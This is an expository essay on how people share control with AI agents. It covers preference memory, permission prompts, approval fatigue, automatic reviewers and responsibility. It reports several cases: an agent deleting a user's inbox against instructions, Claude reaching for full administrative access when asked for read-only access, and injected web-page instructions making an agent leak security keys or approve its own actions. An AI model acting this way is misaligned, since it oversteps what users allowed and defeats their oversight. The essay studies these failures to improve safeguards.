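One of Wu and colleagues' participants complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. Over months of use, this could become a serious nuisance. If the manager has to explain every week which room is the usual one, booking it herself may be just as easy.

Two kinds of memory would help the assistant. It can remember facts, for example that "the usual room" means the small one, which makes its guess more likely to be right. It can also remember how she likes to be consulted, for instance that she wants it to handle room bookings without asking but to check before it messages her family. These preferences affect how much a question bothers her, or how much harm an unapproved action does. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a benchmark for this second kind of memory.

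The benchmark has four simulated users based on television characters, with their names and workplaces changed so that a model can't recognize them. Each has 14 preferences about how the assistant behaves, such as how it asks for missing information and how much it does on its own, and some of these differ between work and personal life. An assistant works with each user for 99 sessions covering four simulated months, during which five preferences change. It has to learn the preferences from how the users react to what it does, because they never state them as settings.

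Li and colleagues tested four 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four kinds of memory. The scores below are averages over the four models.

| Memory | Correct preference chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| A file of notes that the assistant reads in full | 59.2% |
| Three systems that search stored conversations or notes | about 50% |

The search-based systems did essentially no better than choosing at random, which would score 45.2%. In the cases Li and colleagues examined closely, the systems had stored the preference but failed to find it. One user had objected to a reminder he hadn't asked for, and a search system later retrieved the reminder but not the objection. These systems look for text that resembles the user's latest message, and a message about Thursday's room probably has little in common with an old complaint about too many questions.

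Assistants with the notes file did better but often applied a preference in the wrong setting. When a preference differed between work and personal life, they chose correctly in both only 14% of the time, compared with 22% for assistants with no memory. For example, if a manager told such an assistant to stop asking about meeting rooms, it might also stop asking about family plans.

Forgetting was only part of the problem. When Li and colleagues told the models each user's current preference directly, the models chose the correct setting almost every time but didn't always act on it. For the five hardest settings, only 59% of replies followed the preference well. Two of these settings concerned how to ask for missing information. In those, the assistants mostly asked too little and acted on assumptions, much as older models had in Laban and Hayashi's tests. All of MemPABench's users are simulated,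 so the benchmark can't measure how much this would bother a real person.

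## Sharing control with agents that carry out long tasks

When the manager asked for the usual room, she could check the booking as soon as the assistant replied. If she asks an agent to arrange a two-day client visit, it may work for an hour, choosing hotels, writing to the clients, moving meetings and paying deposits, while she is busy elsewhere. She may first hear of its mistakes from a client, whereas LookOut's user was already looking at the screen where its mistakes appeared.

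Small errors also add up. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right and the agent never corrects itself, it finishes without a mistake 37% of the time. Agents do correct some of their errors, so the true figure should be higher. But an early error can be hard to spot later because the rest of the work fits it. An agent that picks the wrong week can still find rooms, book them and report success. Kaur and colleagues warn that, over many steps, a choice that looked plausible at one point can become a commitment for the whole task.

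The manager also can't undo some steps. She can cancel a hotel booking, perhaps for a fee, but she can't recall an email that a client has read. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to read. To enforce it, a developer has to build a check outside the model that blocks each action until she approves it.

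### Five ways to keep control

Developers use five main mechanisms to let a person share control of a long task with an agent. Each applies a principle that Horvitz or Shneiderman had already proposed for much shorter interactions.

| Mechanism | What the person can do | Principle it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Joint planning | Change the agent's plan before it starts | Settle doubts about the goal before acting on it |
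| Permission requests | Approve or refuse a particular action | Weigh the harm of a wrong action against its benefit |
| Progress reports | See what the agent has done and will do next | Keep the work in view |
| Pause and takeover | Stop the agent, do a step by hand, hand the work back | Make the system easy to dismiss and its work easy to correct |
| Undo | Return to an earlier state | Keep actions reversible |

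The mechanisms depend on one another. Undo, for instance, helps only if a report reveals the mistake in time. It works best for programmers, because their tools store earlier versions of the code, but even then a single command can discard unsaved changes.

In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft condensed more than 150 recommendations into 18 guidelines and had 49 designers test them on 20 products. Several resemble Horvitz's principles, such as making a system easy to call up, dismiss and correct, and having it do less when it is unsure of the user's goal. The guidelines fit agents less well where they assume that the user sees a mistake soon after it happens. A user can dismiss a suggested appointment but not forty invitations that an agent has already sent. One guideline is to show users how their actions will affect the system's later behavior.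 Users of an agent also need to know what its next action will do.

### Booking a shuttle with Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that Amershi helped design and that combines most of these mechanisms. In the main example, an employee asks the program to book a shuttle to work. If the request is unclear, the program asks a question. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language, which she can edit. She corrects the booking link and the pick-up spot, and the program starts the task only after she accepts the plan.

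The agent works in a web browser displayed beside its messages. The user can interrupt by clicking in the browser, choose a different seat herself, and hand control back. The agent asks her to enter payment details and approve the booking. Meanwhile, she can start a second task, and a marker shows when either task needs her input. At the end, she can review the agent's actions to check that it booked the right shuttle.

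A component called the action guard decides when to ask for permission. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button can open a menu or buy a ticket, so it is labeled possibly irreversible, and a separate language model judges each click.

The agent can also ask for help, but the rule for when to do so is much less exact. Its written instruction is to try every other approach before asking the user. Mozannar and colleagues had no clear signal for the right moment to interrupt, so they chose the wording through informal trials. Like Horvitz's penalty for asking, the instruction discourages unnecessary questions, but it has no numerical value.

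On 162 questions from GAIA, a set that requires web searches and work with files, Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly by itself and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each task. The agent asked this user for help in only 10% of tasks, but the user also answered in its place in the 18% of tasks where it produced no final answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from the user doing the task rather than from the two working well together.

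Twelve people then tried the system for an hour each, supervising three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. They often edited plans to add their own preferences. They wanted to approve payments and emails, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Several wanted more clarifying questions, which suggests the instruction to ask last was too strict. Some changed the plan partway through and found the agent ignored the changes.

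Checking the results was harder. One participant noticed that the agent had taken aquarium prices from an unofficial site but decided to trust it. Another missed a step and then found it hard to work out what had happened. Participants gave the system a respectable 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five of the twelve said they would like to use it frequently. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether the system saved time.

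The safety tests give the best reason to enforce permissions outside the model. None of the 24 staged attacks succeeded against the normal version. When the researchers switched off its protections, instructions hidden in web pages could make the agent send out private security keys, or log in to its own control page and approve its own actions.

Magentic-UI's plan mostly assigns steps to software. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that negotiates who does each step, which is close to the highest of Allen's levels. To decide whether to ask for help, the robot compares the time it expects to need, including likely failures, with the person's time. It multiplies the person's time by how much more that time is worth, then divides by the probability that the person will agree. Suppose a step would take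 the robot 90 seconds and a person 20, and her time counts three times as much as the robot's. If she is 50% likely to agree, asking her counts as 20 × 3 / 0.5 = 120 seconds, so the robot does the step. If she is 90% likely to agree, it counts as 67 seconds, so the robot asks. In trials with 18 people, this robot succeeded more often than one controlled by a language model alone, and over three-quarters of participants preferred it.

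### How people supervise a coding agent

The largest body of data on real use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed sessions with the company's own programming agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asked for approval before each action, but users could switch to approving everything automatically.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
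| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops working. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but users who trusted the agent less may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And users who interrupt more often don't necessarily interrupt at the right moments.

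The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval (11%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

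In a wider sample of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Of all actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and the researchers found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result before releasing it. Supervision may look quite different in law or medicine.

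### Whether people read what they approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This contrast suggests that people's attention is better spent on planning with the agent than on approving its commands. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are harmless, and people may reject a plan just to improve it.

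In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

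Reading an approval request carefully doesn't help if the request leaves out what the user needs to know. *Let the Agent Do It?* and similar studies of users attribute many approvals to fatigue, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts 31 of 290 reports in which the request itself gave the user too little information. For example, a command to run a setup file looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that judging an action may require information beyond the action itself. Copying a client list to a shared folder may be harmless until a later step makes the folder public.

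### What a hundred requests cost

Suppose an agent asks its manager for permission to take 100 actions a day, one of them harmful, and she spends 10 seconds on each request. Answering them all takes her nearly 17 minutes. If five of the actions are irreversible and the agent asks only about those, she spends 50 seconds.

Which policy is safer depends on how her attention changes over the day. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. The table applies this rule, with the decline starting after 25 requests, alongside two other assumptions. The harmful request is equally likely to come at any point in the day.

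| Assumption about attention | Chance of catching it when asked about all 100 | Chance when asked about 5, if it is among them | Share of harmful actions that must be among the 5 for both policies to catch equally many |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never tires and catches 90% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| She catches 17% in the first 50 requests and 5% afterwards, like Anthropic's testers | 11% | 17% | 65% |
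| She tires as in Turan's simulation | 56% | 100% | 56% |

If she never tires, asking her about everything can only catch more harmful actions, and she has to decide whether the extra catches are worth 16 minutes a day. If she behaves like the testers, she catches one harmful action for about every two and a half hours she spends answering requests. Asking only about the five reduces this to about five minutes per catch, provided the harmful action is always among them.

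That condition is hard to meet. A guard may class reading a bank statement as reversible because it changes nothing, but if the agent passes the information on, nobody can undo the disclosure. Asking less also assumes that someone will notice reversible harm and undo it. However, it also saves the time she needs to return to her own work, which the 10 seconds leave out and which the interruption experiments suggest is a large part of the burden.

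Turan's own simulation used 125 coding actions, chosen mostly to be hard to judge. With the limit at 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. More review can be less safe in the simulation because it assumes that reviewers tire, so the result doesn't show how quickly real people tire.

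### Rules and automatic reviewers

One way to reduce requests for approval is to let people set rules in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another relied on a model to review them. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

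The rules reduced requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but people with rules blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% for those who approved each action and 54% for the automatic reviewer. The people with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. Fewer requests therefore don't guarantee more careful answers. Yan compared the three designs as wholes, so we can't tell from the study which feature of the rules caused the difference.

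Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, even when they had to approve everything. Reviewing was their only job, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. The testers were busy coding and saw one dangerous command in a long series of harmless ones, which is closer to the manager's situation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's work to check whether its supervisor is still paying attention. It also recommends sharing long reviews among several people, none of whom benefits from approving the work.

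Companies increasingly replace the human reviewer with an automatic one. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant requests for permission and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control. Claude Code's auto mode uses such a reviewer, a classifier that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. After a block, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to asking for approval.

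This classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. People caught only 6 that it missed, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943 of 1,053. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, and a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constant requests, but wants independent confirmation of the company's security claims. He points out that a project's instructions could tell an agent to install a tool that secretly copies its data, and he doubts that any reviewer would recognize this.

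Permissions also don't cover everything users care about. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace but did more than the task required.

### Who answers for an action nobody reviewed

The case for delegation is stronger now than when Maes made it in 1997, because agents can do much more. Vorwerck argues in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* that a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last hours or run in parallel. Anthropic also opposes laws that would require people to approve every action, and says people need to be able to monitor an agent and intervene when it matters.

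Shneiderman has changed his position too. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that a good design can offer a lot of both automation and human control, and that designers were wrong to treat them as opposite ends of one scale. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure while the photographer sees the result and decides when to shoot. He also wants systems to keep records, as an aircraft's flight recorder does, so that investigators can examine them after a failure, and he wants organizations to accept independent oversight.

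This brings him closer to Maes, and he would probably approve of much of Magentic-UI. But the photographer is present and can take another picture. The manager has control over the client visit only if she can learn of a bad step and stop it in time. Watching the agent and interrupting it can protect her from a slow mistake, but not from a fast one that she can't reverse. An email, for example, has to be stopped before the agent sends it, which requires either her approval or a rule she set earlier.

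In 1997 Maes argued that people should be responsible for the agents they delegate to. Dias Ferreira develops a similar view. In his terms, an agent acts for a *principal*, the person who grants it a *mandate*. The mandate is authority that the principal can withdraw, and while it lasts, it makes the principal responsible for the agent's behavior. The agent's *owner*, who may be someone else, keeps the agent running and must be able to shut it down.

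This works well while the agent does only what it was asked to do. But in one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped it. If the classifier had failed, it would have been hard to say that the person had authorized the result, and nobody else would have reviewed it. The person may not have chosen automatic review either. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, unless users had already chosen another setting.

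Requiring a person to click "approve" would identify who made the decision, but most of the testers approved a dangerous command, and few people would call that a review. Shneiderman's records could help investigators find out whether the user, the classifier or a default setting allowed an action. The investigators would still have to decide how much to blame a user who was answering her hundredth request of the day, and how much to blame the company that designed the requests.
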